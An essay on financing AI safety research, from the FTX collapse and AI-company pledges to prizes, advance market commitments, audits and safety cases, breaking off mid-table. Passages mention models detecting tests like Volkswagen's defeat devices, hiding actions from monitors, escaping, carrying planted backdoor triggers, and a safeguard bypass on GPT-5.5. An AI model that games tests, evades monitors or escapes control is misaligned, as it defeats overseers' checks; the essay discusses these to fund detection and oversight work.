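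In early November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX couldn't pay them. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Even grantees who had already received their FTX money risked losing it. Under American law, the managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made in the two years before it failed, in some cases from people who knew nothing of any fraud. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects with FTX grants, agreed to repay about $27 million. The Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety group, decided to return a $1.25 million grant.

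Other donors were poorly placed to fill the gap. Meta, a main source of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, lost almost two-thirds of its market value in 2022. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, paused most new commitments for long-term risks that November while it worked out a stricter standard for grants. People who had left secure jobs for Future Fund grants had to compete with other applicants for less money.

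The Future Fund depended on one fortune, which came from one company. It would have done less damage if it had promised only money it already held in cash, although the company's bankruptcy could still have threatened that money.

### Promises from AI companies

A company can fund safety research directly by giving its own researchers staff and compute. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, and pledged it a fifth of the compute the company had secured. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much more capable than people. It planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, test it thoroughly, and then use large amounts of compute to have it do much of the remaining work.

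Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had come second to products. The journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that the team never received the promised 20% of compute and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

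This was hard to dispute because the promise was vague. OpenAI hadn't said how much of the compute the team would get each year, or who would check. Nobody outside the company had a contract to enforce. OpenAI still does alignment research, and the four-year target expires in July 2027.

Companies have also funded safety research by outsiders. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which set up an AI Safety Fund that October with just over $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists. Manifund reports that the fund distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025, has announced no grantees since December 2025, and appears to be winding down. The fund plans to spend the rest on narrow, urgent projects.

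This fund seems to have delivered what was promised, but nobody has refilled it. The companies had no obligation to continue, and cost can't be the reason they didn't, since OpenAI alone burns through $10 million in about two hours at the rate CNA reports for 2026.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that employed researchers. In 2019 it moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary, and the nonprofit's expenses fell to $3.3 million from $51 million the year before, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to an OpenAI tax filing.

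The company's restructuring in October 2025 made the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, rich on paper. It started 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with shares and share rights worth $167 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year (Fortune, 2026). The table compares the Foundation's wealth and promises with its payments.

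| Stage | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and share rights | $167 billion | End of 2025 |
| Commitment to health and AI resilience, with no end date | $25 billion | October 2025 |
| Grants planned over one year | $1 billion | March 2026 |
| Grant agreements approved | Over $750 million | Late September 2026 |
| Grant agreements approved | $1 billion | Early December 2026 |
| Cash paid | Nearly $200 million | Late September 2026 |
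| Cash paid | Several hundred million dollars | Early December 2026 |

The December figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Based on these figures, the Foundation appears to have met its one-year goal in about eight months, though the goal is measured in approved agreements, not cash.

The $1 billion is only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be over $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it isn't legally a private foundation. The head of one Californian foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that an early round of $40.5 million was embarrassingly small for an organisation with such resources.

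Much of the money has gone to other causes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists another $50 million in grants to 163 community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets. These may be good grants, but AI safety researchers can't plan around the Foundation's total without knowing how much of it goes to safety.

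### Wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). By the end of the first day of trading, the pledge was worth about $131 billion.

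In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set level. About half the employees take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches their gifts of shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

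The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* estimates these commitments at roughly 20% of the company, or $300 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives $156 billion for the fund, staff pledges and company matches. That figure must exclude the founders' pledge, since the pledge and the fund alone total $187 billion. Adding the pledge gives $268 billion, or 18% of the company, which is close to the Straits Times estimate.

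None of this money is reserved for AI safety research. Anthropic says it does its own safety research and suggests the fund might support ordinary charities or workers who lose their jobs to AI. But if the founders gave away 5% of their $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, about as much as all the outside funding counted for 2025.

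PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models this funding based on when donors can sell their shares, how much they pay out each year, and what fraction goes to AI safety. In the main case, new funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays nearly level. Anthropic's founders provide $3.68 billion of the yearly total, and the OpenAI Foundation provides the rest. The jump comes mostly from the assumption that both can sell many more shares from 2028. PierreChuzeville describes the model as a scenario, not a forecast, and thinks the field couldn't use most of the money at first.

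### Why the money may not arrive

Most of this wealth has been pledged but not yet given. If a founder pledges 80% of a fortune without choosing the causes, no charity has a legal claim to the money. The philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis told ABC News that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge promise at least half their wealth to charity. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that only one living couple among the American signatories of 2010 had already given that much. The others still have time, since the pledge allows people to give in their wills.

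Gifts that employees have already made are harder to reverse. Many employees use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes grants on the donor's advice. The donor can't take the shares back, but the law sets no deadline for the account to pay out. Donor-advised funds in the United States held more than $326 billion in fiscal year 2024, and over a third of accounts make no grants in a typical year. Many Anthropic employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

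The amounts also rise and fall with the value of the companies the research is about. The Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's sale. OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion that autumn and got $1.25 trillion, as Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports. If the Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, the difference is worth nearly $40 billion to it, about 20 times the outside funding expected for AI safety in 2026.

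The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has argued that a charity can sensibly invest in an industry whose effects it fights, because the investment pays most when the industry is growing and the charity has more to do. This would be a reason to keep the AI shares if the danger came from rapid, profitable progress, but they would probably fall after an accident that led governments to restrict the technology.

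A fund that held $10 billion entirely in AI shares and spent 5% of its value a year would give away $500 million. If an accident halved the price of the shares, it could give only $250 million, just when researchers had new failures to study. If it had already moved half its money into assets that kept their value, it could give $375 million. That seems a good reason to sell some shares early. Anthropic's founders sold a little over 23 million shares in November, worth about $1.9 billion, but that is only about 1% of what they own.

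### Taking money from the companies under study

A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares would lose money if researchers showed that the company's models were unsafe to sell. The founders' pledge doesn't remove this financial interest. If the seven founders hold equal stakes, each will still have about $4 billion in shares after giving away 80%.

Medicine provides evidence of how such an interest affects research. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined many comparisons of drug and device studies and found that those sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. The usual checks of study quality didn't explain the difference, so sponsors may have influenced less visible choices, such as which treatment to compare the drug with.

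AI companies benefit most from safety research that also improves their products, less from tests that uncover dangerous capabilities, and least from research on whether governments should stop companies from training larger models. Companies could therefore fund a lot of good alignment research and still leave important questions with little funding. Researchers may avoid these questions even if no donor forbids them, because they want their next application to succeed.

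The largest funder has had close ties to the AI companies for years. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, but Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

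The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest because it controls OpenAI. Inside Philanthropy notes that it is unusual for a charity to steer a company towards a public sale of shares. If the Foundation's board delayed a model for safety reasons, it might also reduce the money available for its grants.

Funders have tried several safeguards against conflicts of interest. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that, by default, it would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. It gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, so it doesn't profit if its policy grants help one of those companies. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. But the rule doesn't affect shares that Coefficient's donors own, so it would do little about the conflict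 of interest of a future donor from Anthropic.

The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. These rules give the clearest protection against donor influence, but they exclude what may become the field's largest source of money. Astralis planned to raise about $100 million in 2026, which suggests that a funder can reach a useful size under these rules.

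### AISI's pooled fund

The Alignment Project accepts company money but puts a government body between the companies and the researchers. AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project offered grants, up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon, and private investment for start-ups.

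By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million. The average grant would be £450,000 if all of it went to the first 60 projects, but the real average was probably lower because AISI planned a second round for that summer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists backers including public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropic funders, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic.

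In a pool like this, a researcher who criticises OpenAI doesn't have to ask OpenAI for the next grant, but a company that dislikes the results can still decline to contribute again. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the pool and nearly half its growth since the launch. Two of the seven advisers also have company ties. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Their expertise is useful, but someone without such ties should make the final decision on grants that concern those companies.

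A pool would be safer if companies paid several years' contributions in advance and couldn't withdraw. Company money is better suited to alignment methods that companies want to use themselves. Funders without AI shares could pay for audits, dangerous-capability tests and research on possible limits to development.

### A permanent endowment or a closing date

A donor who wants to support the field for decades can create an endowment, which invests a gift and spends only the returns. The alternative is to spend the whole sum within a set period. The table compares the two approaches for a gift of $1 billion, assuming that it earns 5% a year above inflation and that one researcher costs $500,000 a year, including compute.

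| Plan | Spending a year | Researchers supported | Total spent by year 10 | Total spent by year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close after 10 years | $130 million | About 260 | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Close after 20 years | $80 million | About 160 | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Permanent endowment | $50 million | 100 | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The endowment takes 26 years to spend what the ten-year plan spends in 10. If the danger arrived in year 10, the endowment would still hold its original $1 billion, which could have paid for research while there was time. Gan's model of compute for safety also favours early work. For most AI safety research, a donor should therefore prefer a closing date 10 or 20 years away.

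Endowments can also offer permanent jobs, and their researchers don't need to please a living donor. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is an encouraging example, though it started slowly. In 1953 the businessman Howard Hughes gave it all the shares in his company, Hughes Aircraft, and made himself its only trustee. For many years the institute spent little on research compared with the company's value. In 1985, nine years after Hughes died, new trustees sold the company to General Motors for about $5 billion. The institute invested the proceeds and became one of the largest private funders of biomedical research in the United States.

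Like the institute before that sale, the OpenAI Foundation has enormous wealth in one company and spends modestly. It could use part of the proceeds from any future share sale to endow professorships or an independent testing laboratory, whose work will be necessary as long as companies release new models. The rest could go into funds that must spend it by a fixed date.

A closing date helps grantees only if they know it early. In 2025 the Gates Foundation announced that it would spend about $200 billion and close at the end of 2045, which gave its grantees 20 years' notice.

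## Paying for results and requiring them by law

Grants and endowments pay for research before anyone knows whether it will succeed. A government or donor can instead promise to pay for a result once somebody produces it. Such a promise adds little to this year's budget and costs almost nothing if everyone fails. A legislature can also require companies to produce the result at their own expense.

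### How a promise to pay later starts work now

Suppose a tool for testing AI models would cost $20 million to develop and has a one-in-four chance of working. A company that pays for this itself needs a payment of at least $80 million for success to break even on average. If the payment comes five years after the spending and investors want a 10% annual return, it needs to be about $129 million. A promise of $30 million would attract only teams that already had a grant or wanted the tool for their own use.

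The company also has to believe that the buyer will pay. Once the company has spent the $20 million, the buyer can offer a price that barely covers the cost of supplying the tool, and the company will do better to accept than to sell nothing. If the company expects this, it won't start. Economists call this the hold-up problem. An advance market commitment is meant to solve it by having the buyer make a binding promise, before the product exists, to buy anything that meets a set specification.

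Even a sincere promise fails if the payer runs out of money. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI. After FTX collapsed that November, a note added to Beckstead and colleagues' *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022) warned people already writing entries that the prizes would very probably not be paid.

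### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The first full trial of an advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, when the bacterium was killing an estimated 700,000 or more young children a year in developing countries, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. The World Bank guaranteed the money, so vaccine makers didn't have to rely on six separate donors.

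To qualify, a vaccine had to cover three named strains and, in total, the strains behind at least 60% of serious pneumococcal disease in the target region. An independent committee judged whether it did.

Under the price rule described in *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), companies signed ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose, and received a share of the $1.5 billion fund in proportion to the capacity they promised. Poor countries needed about 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year earned 15% of the fund, or $225 million. This was paid as an extra $3.50 on each of its first 64 million doses, about two years' supply, after which the company had to keep selling at the capped price. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) presents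 this as an exchange in which donors pay a premium at the start and companies accept a lower price over the long term.

Tying payment to capacity stopped a company from building a small factory and slowly collecting the whole fund. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, and both later expanded. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and annual deliveries exceeded 160 million doses. A third company, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 with a cheaper version. By early 2020, more than 150 million children had received a pneumococcal vaccine through the programme, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

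Economists and campaigners disagree about how much of this the commitment caused. Suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge, so it can't have prompted most of the research. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned for a lower price. Kremer and his co-authors, who helped design the programme, accept that nobody knows what would have happened without it, and that at least one company would probably have taken part for less. But they argue that a refusal by the companies would have done far more harm than overpaying them. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would stay out.

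Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international body bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. But the vaccines differed in more than their funding, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to the commitment.

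The case is fairly good evidence that a commitment can get a nearly finished product made in large quantities, but it offers little evidence on whether a commitment can start research on a distant goal, which was the original idea. Kremer and colleagues suspect that politicians prefer near targets because companies with products almost ready lobby for them and success comes before the next election. They suggest launching commitments for near and distant targets together.

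### Prizes and what their judges can verify

A prize pays for an achievement instead of a supply of goods. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea to within half a degree, or about 30 nautical miles at the equator. The clockmaker John Harrison built a watch that easily met this limit on a voyage to Barbados in 1764. The judges paid him half and withheld the rest, because one accurate watch didn't prove that other makers could produce more. Parliament gave him most of the remainder in 1773.

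AI safety prizes could lead to the same argument, since a method that works on one model may fail on the next. The rules would have to specify in advance which models count, how many successes are enough and how often a team may try.

A prize could reward a tool that finds planted faults, such as a hidden phrase that makes a model misbehave. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* treats such triggers as a serious risk for models in military and economic use, so the tool would have buyers. Suppose the judges plant 20 faults and pay for finding at least 18. A tool with an 80% chance of finding each fault isn't good enough, but it would pass by luck about one time in five. If its makers could enter five times, with new faults each time, they would have about a two-in-three chance of winning at least once. With 200 faults and a threshold of 180, the same tool would pass a single attempt less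 than once in a thousand. The judges would also have to include models without faults, or a tool that reported a fault everywhere would win.

The table lists results that a funder might specify.

| Result | What a judge could check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that finds planted faults | Faults found and false alarms, on models new to the makers | Natural faults may be harder to find |
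| Cheaper monitoring of AI agents | Cost at a fixed rate of detection | Later models may learn to hide what they do |
| Independent inspection | Who inspected, what access they had, what they reported | The inspectors may have missed the main problem |
| Verified proof about a piece of software | Whether a proof-checking program accepts it | The proven property may not be the one that matters |
| General solution to alignment | Nothing that experts agree on | The judges could pay for a failure |

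A proof is the easiest of these to check, because a computer can verify every step. But a proof that a program never sends data outside its sandbox (a closed environment for running a model) holds only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. And nobody can yet define "does what its users intend" precisely enough to prove that a large model does it.

The essay *AI safety prizes* considers a grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, for solving alignment as a whole. A diverse panel of researchers would have to agree with high certainty that somebody had done so. The essay favors rewarding smaller advances along the way. That seems right, because a team can't easily raise money on the chance of winning a prize that depends on unanimous agreement and may be many years away.

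A funder can also award prizes for good work that is already finished. By the end of September 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund had paid $75,000 in such prizes for research on keeping AI systems open to correction, according to Manifund. The funder doesn't have to specify the results in advance, but researchers can't be sure what the judges will like, so they have less reason to start the work.

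Other prizes have paid for better tests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that SafeBench, a competition funded by Schmidt Sciences, gave $250,000 to eight new benchmarks out of nearly a hundred entries. One winner tests defences against planted backdoors. A later, larger prize could judge its entries with that kind of benchmark, provided the organisers kept the final test cases secret.

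### The inspection prize

The largest current example is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize of $5 million to $20 million for inspections between frontier AI companies. The fund's original donor, Jaan Tallinn, will give at least $5 million. He has offered up to $5 million more, matching every two dollars from other funders with one of his own, so $10 million from them would bring the total to $20 million.

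According to the Chinese news report *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), an eligible inspection involves three organisations. An independent body with auditing expertise starts and leads the inspection. A rival AI company, working as that body's contractor, supplies staff, compute and AI systems. The company under inspection agrees to let them examine how it secures models before release, including against escape and theft.

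This arrangement gives the auditor skills found mostly inside the companies. The rival has a reason to help because an escaped model could harm it too, though a company may hesitate to let a competitor see its security. The prize goes to non-governmental bodies for initiating inspections, so it doesn't need to be large enough to attract a frontier company. The prize has no deadline, and organisers can ask in advance whether a plan would qualify. They can also apply for a grant towards the work, which removes much of the financial risk for a small nonprofit.

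The judges can check that an inspection took place on these terms, but they will find it harder to tell whether it was thorough. A prize that paid more for each serious flaw found would encourage inspectors to search harder, but it would also give the company more reason to refuse the inspection.

An advance market commitment could extend this to tools that many developers need. A group of funders might promise to pay part of the price each time a developer or government tester used a qualifying fault-finding tool, and require the tool's makers to license it to everyone at a capped price. Payment would then depend on whether buyers found the tool useful, as well as on a laboratory test. Alphabet and Meta, both large AI developers, joined such a scheme in 2022, when they were among the companies that pledged $925 million to buy carbon removal, mostly from methods that barely existed.

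### How the Clean Air Act created a market

Before 1970, American car makers had little reason to spend money on cleaner exhausts, because buyers wouldn't pay extra for cleaner air that everyone would share. The government had accused the companies of colluding to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case in 1969.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year than 1970 models did. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. No mass-produced car met these limits when Congress set them. Companies faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car they sold in breach of the law, or up to $10 billion for a million cars.

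Engineers already knew about catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Eugene Houdry had developed a version for cars in the 1950s, but leaded petrol ruined it, and there was no market for it until the 1970 law created one. Corning then developed a ceramic honeycomb to hold the catalyst, and chemical companies worked on the coating. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974.

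The car makers asked for more time in 1972. The EPA refused, but a court ordered it to reconsider, and in 1973 the agency granted a one-year delay. Honda had meanwhile built an engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, which weakened the American companies' claim that nobody could meet them. The agency also set interim limits, which were still strict enough that most American cars of the 1975 model year had converters.

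Congress and the EPA postponed the full limits several more times, partly because of the oil crisis. The limit for unburned fuel took effect in 1980, five years late, and the one for carbon monoxide in 1981, six years late. Congress loosened the target for nitrogen oxides, and the original figure didn't apply until 1994. Still, in a decade the industry made a change that it had avoided for much longer.

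The law relied on a number that a machine could measure and a penalty that threatened sales. Suppliers and a foreign rival also gained from showing that the limits could be met. AI safety has potential suppliers of this kind. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended the automatic monitoring of its models, which uses an estimated 20% on top of the compute it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a law required such monitoring, a company that spends $1 billion a year on the computing being monitored would spend another $200 million a year on monitoring. Researchers who halved that cost could save the company $100 million a year.

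### Audits and safety cases

Laws on frontier AI have so far required much less than the Clean Air Act did. California lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls on the state to build up its capacity to check what they disclose.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements for a safety framework,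 a document setting out how the company will assess and reduce catastrophic risks (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

OpenAI has proposed a different check, based on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Nuclear power and aviation have used them for decades. A developer might claim that a model can't do serious damage during training because it has no route to the internet, and because monitors would catch an attempt to find one. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out. If the evidence for a claim is missing, the developer knows what research it needs.

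On 29 September 2026, during a pause in its own training, OpenAI said companies should submit a safety case before frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Several senior managers would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing model releases.

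| | Clean Air Act limits | Illinois audits | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Emissions below a fixed number | That it has met the law's framework requirements | That a training run is safe enough |
| Who judges | A federal agency | An outside auditor it hires | Its own senior managers |
| When | Before sale | Once a year | Before training |
| If it fails | Fines of up to $10,000 a car | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Any reviewer can stop the run |

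Safety review under the Illinois law is more independent than OpenAI's internal review, but the consequences are weaker. The largest Illinois fine, given in Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), is less than the cash OpenAI burns in a day. Stopping a training run could cost a company far more, but OpenAI's reviewers work for the company that wants the run. Outside reviewers can find problems that internal ones miss. Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

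Neither arrangement is sure to fund much research. A company could pass an Illinois audit with a modest framework and good records, which would create more work for auditors than for scientists. To have the effect of the 1970 limits, a law would need a measurable standard that existing methods can't meet but better ones plausibly could. For example, it could require developers to find a rising share of planted faults before releasing a model.

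### The cheapest evidence that passes

Companies that must pass a test will look for the cheapest way to pass it. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. It sold such cars for years before researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI testers have a harder problem, because a model may detect a test even if its developer never intended it to.

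Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case, which the manufacturer had finished the year before, was full of errors and left many hazards unresolved. Those who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds serious limits in the safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed, and argues that these researchers should learn more from industries with longer experience.

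Conflicts of interest make this worse when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. The best evidence comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other staff repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

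Illinois screens auditors for conflicts of interest, but the developer still hires them. The state could instead collect the fees and assign the auditors itself. Checking an auditor's work by repeating the measurement is harder for AI, since nobody knows the true number of faults in a model. But a regulator could plant faults in a model and see how many the auditors report.

Auditors also need to test the version that customers will use. In April 2026 AISI found a way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A law could give testers access to the final version and delay its release until they had finished.

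Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the institute AVERI to promote independent audits. He and more than 30 other experts have proposed four levels of assurance, from the limited outside testing common today to checks strong enough for an international treaty, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. A law could require a low level at first and raise it on dates set in advance, giving researchers time to develop better methods.

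Brundage also expects insurers and large customers to demand audits even if no law requires them. An insurer that has to pay for an accident has a reason to reject weak evidence. But it will care mainly about losses its policies cover, such as those from an interruption to a customer's business, and no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes that AI safety research is meant to prevent.

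## How fast a research field can grow

Grants, levies and legal requirements could each bring AI safety research more money than it can use well at first. A field's absorptive capacity, the amount of new money it can use well in a given time, depends mainly on people. A funder can transfer $100 million in a day, but researchers take years to gain experience, however much money is available.

### What limits growth

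A shortage of experienced researchers usually limits how fast a field can grow, because they choose the problems, notice when a result is wrong and train newcomers. Suppose a field has 200 people able to supervise others, each can take on two newcomers at a time, and training lasts two years. The field can train 200 newcomers a year, whatever its budget. If newcomers need another four years of practice before they can supervise anyone, the number of supervisors stays close to 200 for six years. Funders can speed up growth a little by paying for engineers and administrators, who free up supervisors' time, or by recruiting experienced people from fields such as computer security.

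Newcomers also need an employer that can manage them. FAR.AI's plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year would leave about half its researchers with less than a year at the organisation. Compute is easier to add because a team with money can rent it, but the companies that hold the most capable models may limit access to them. Deciding which proposals to fund also takes much of the same expertise as the research.

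### The doubling of the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, grew very quickly and then stopped. In 1998 a coalition of both parties in Congress wanted to double its budget over ten years, and the Clinton administration chose five. The budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion by 2003. It then grew by 3% in 2004, 2.2% in 2005 and almost nothing in the next two years. By 2007 rising research costs had cut its real value by 10.9%. The main study of what followed is by two economists, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*

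The NIH used the money for both more grants and larger ones. Between 1998 and 2003, the number of research grants rose by 37%, to about 46,000, and the average grant size rose by 38%, to about $400,000, before adjusting for inflation. The table tracks applications for new projects under the R01, the standard grant scientists use to run a laboratory.

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Success rate at first submission | Average award |
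|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | 18.7% | $217,000 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | 17.0% | $345,000 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | 7.9% | $360,000 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | 8.4% | $383,000 |

Even at the peak of the doubling, applicants had about the same chance of winning an award as before, because applications had risen as fast as awards. When the growth stopped, awards fell by a fifth in three years while applications kept rising. Cuts to existing projects' budgets funded the partial recovery in 2007.

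Freeman and Van Reenen use a small model to explain why scientists applied more often as their chances fell. If each application has a chance *p* of winning, a second one raises the chance of getting at least one grant by *p*(1 − *p*). A leading scientist with a 95% chance gains less than 5 percentage points from a second application, which is hardly worth the work. If cuts lower that chance to 70%, a second application adds 21 points, so the scientist writes two. Scientists then spend more time writing proposals and have less time to review their colleagues' proposals.

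Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate for NIH grant applicants fell from 20.5% to 14.7% among those who had never held an NIH grant and from 35.1% to 23.6% among those who had, a slightly larger fall in proportion. Young scientists suffered more at an earlier stage, when they looked for academic jobs. During the doubling, laboratories hired many more postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary jobs), while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. About three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20–30% of the larger group in the 2000s could expect a place in academic research.

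This imbalance dates from the early 1980s, before the doubling, and the doubling didn't correct it. The average scientist receiving a first R01 was 35 in 1970 and almost 43 in 2005, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, the two economists' shorter account in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

Nobody has shown clearly that the extra money produced more science. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999 but didn't speed up. It might have grown more slowly without the doubling, and paper counts don't measure quality. In *Doubling Down* (Sampat, 2024), a review of the episode, Bhaven Sampat, a historian of wartime research, calls the effects "mixed, at best". He notes that annual budgets pressure officials to spend the money quickly, and he prefers gradual, sustained increases.

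### Fast and slow growth compared

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that growth should be steadier because opening five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of opening one. The field also needs many recruits while it grows and few once it stops growing.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 5% leave each year, and a funder wants to grow it to 2,000. The fast plan adds 200 researchers a year for five years, and the slow plan adds 100 a year for ten. Under either plan, the field also has to recruit replacements for those who leave.

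| Year | Fast plan: researchers | Fast plan: recruits | Slow plan: researchers | Slow plan: recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 250 | 1,100 | 150 |
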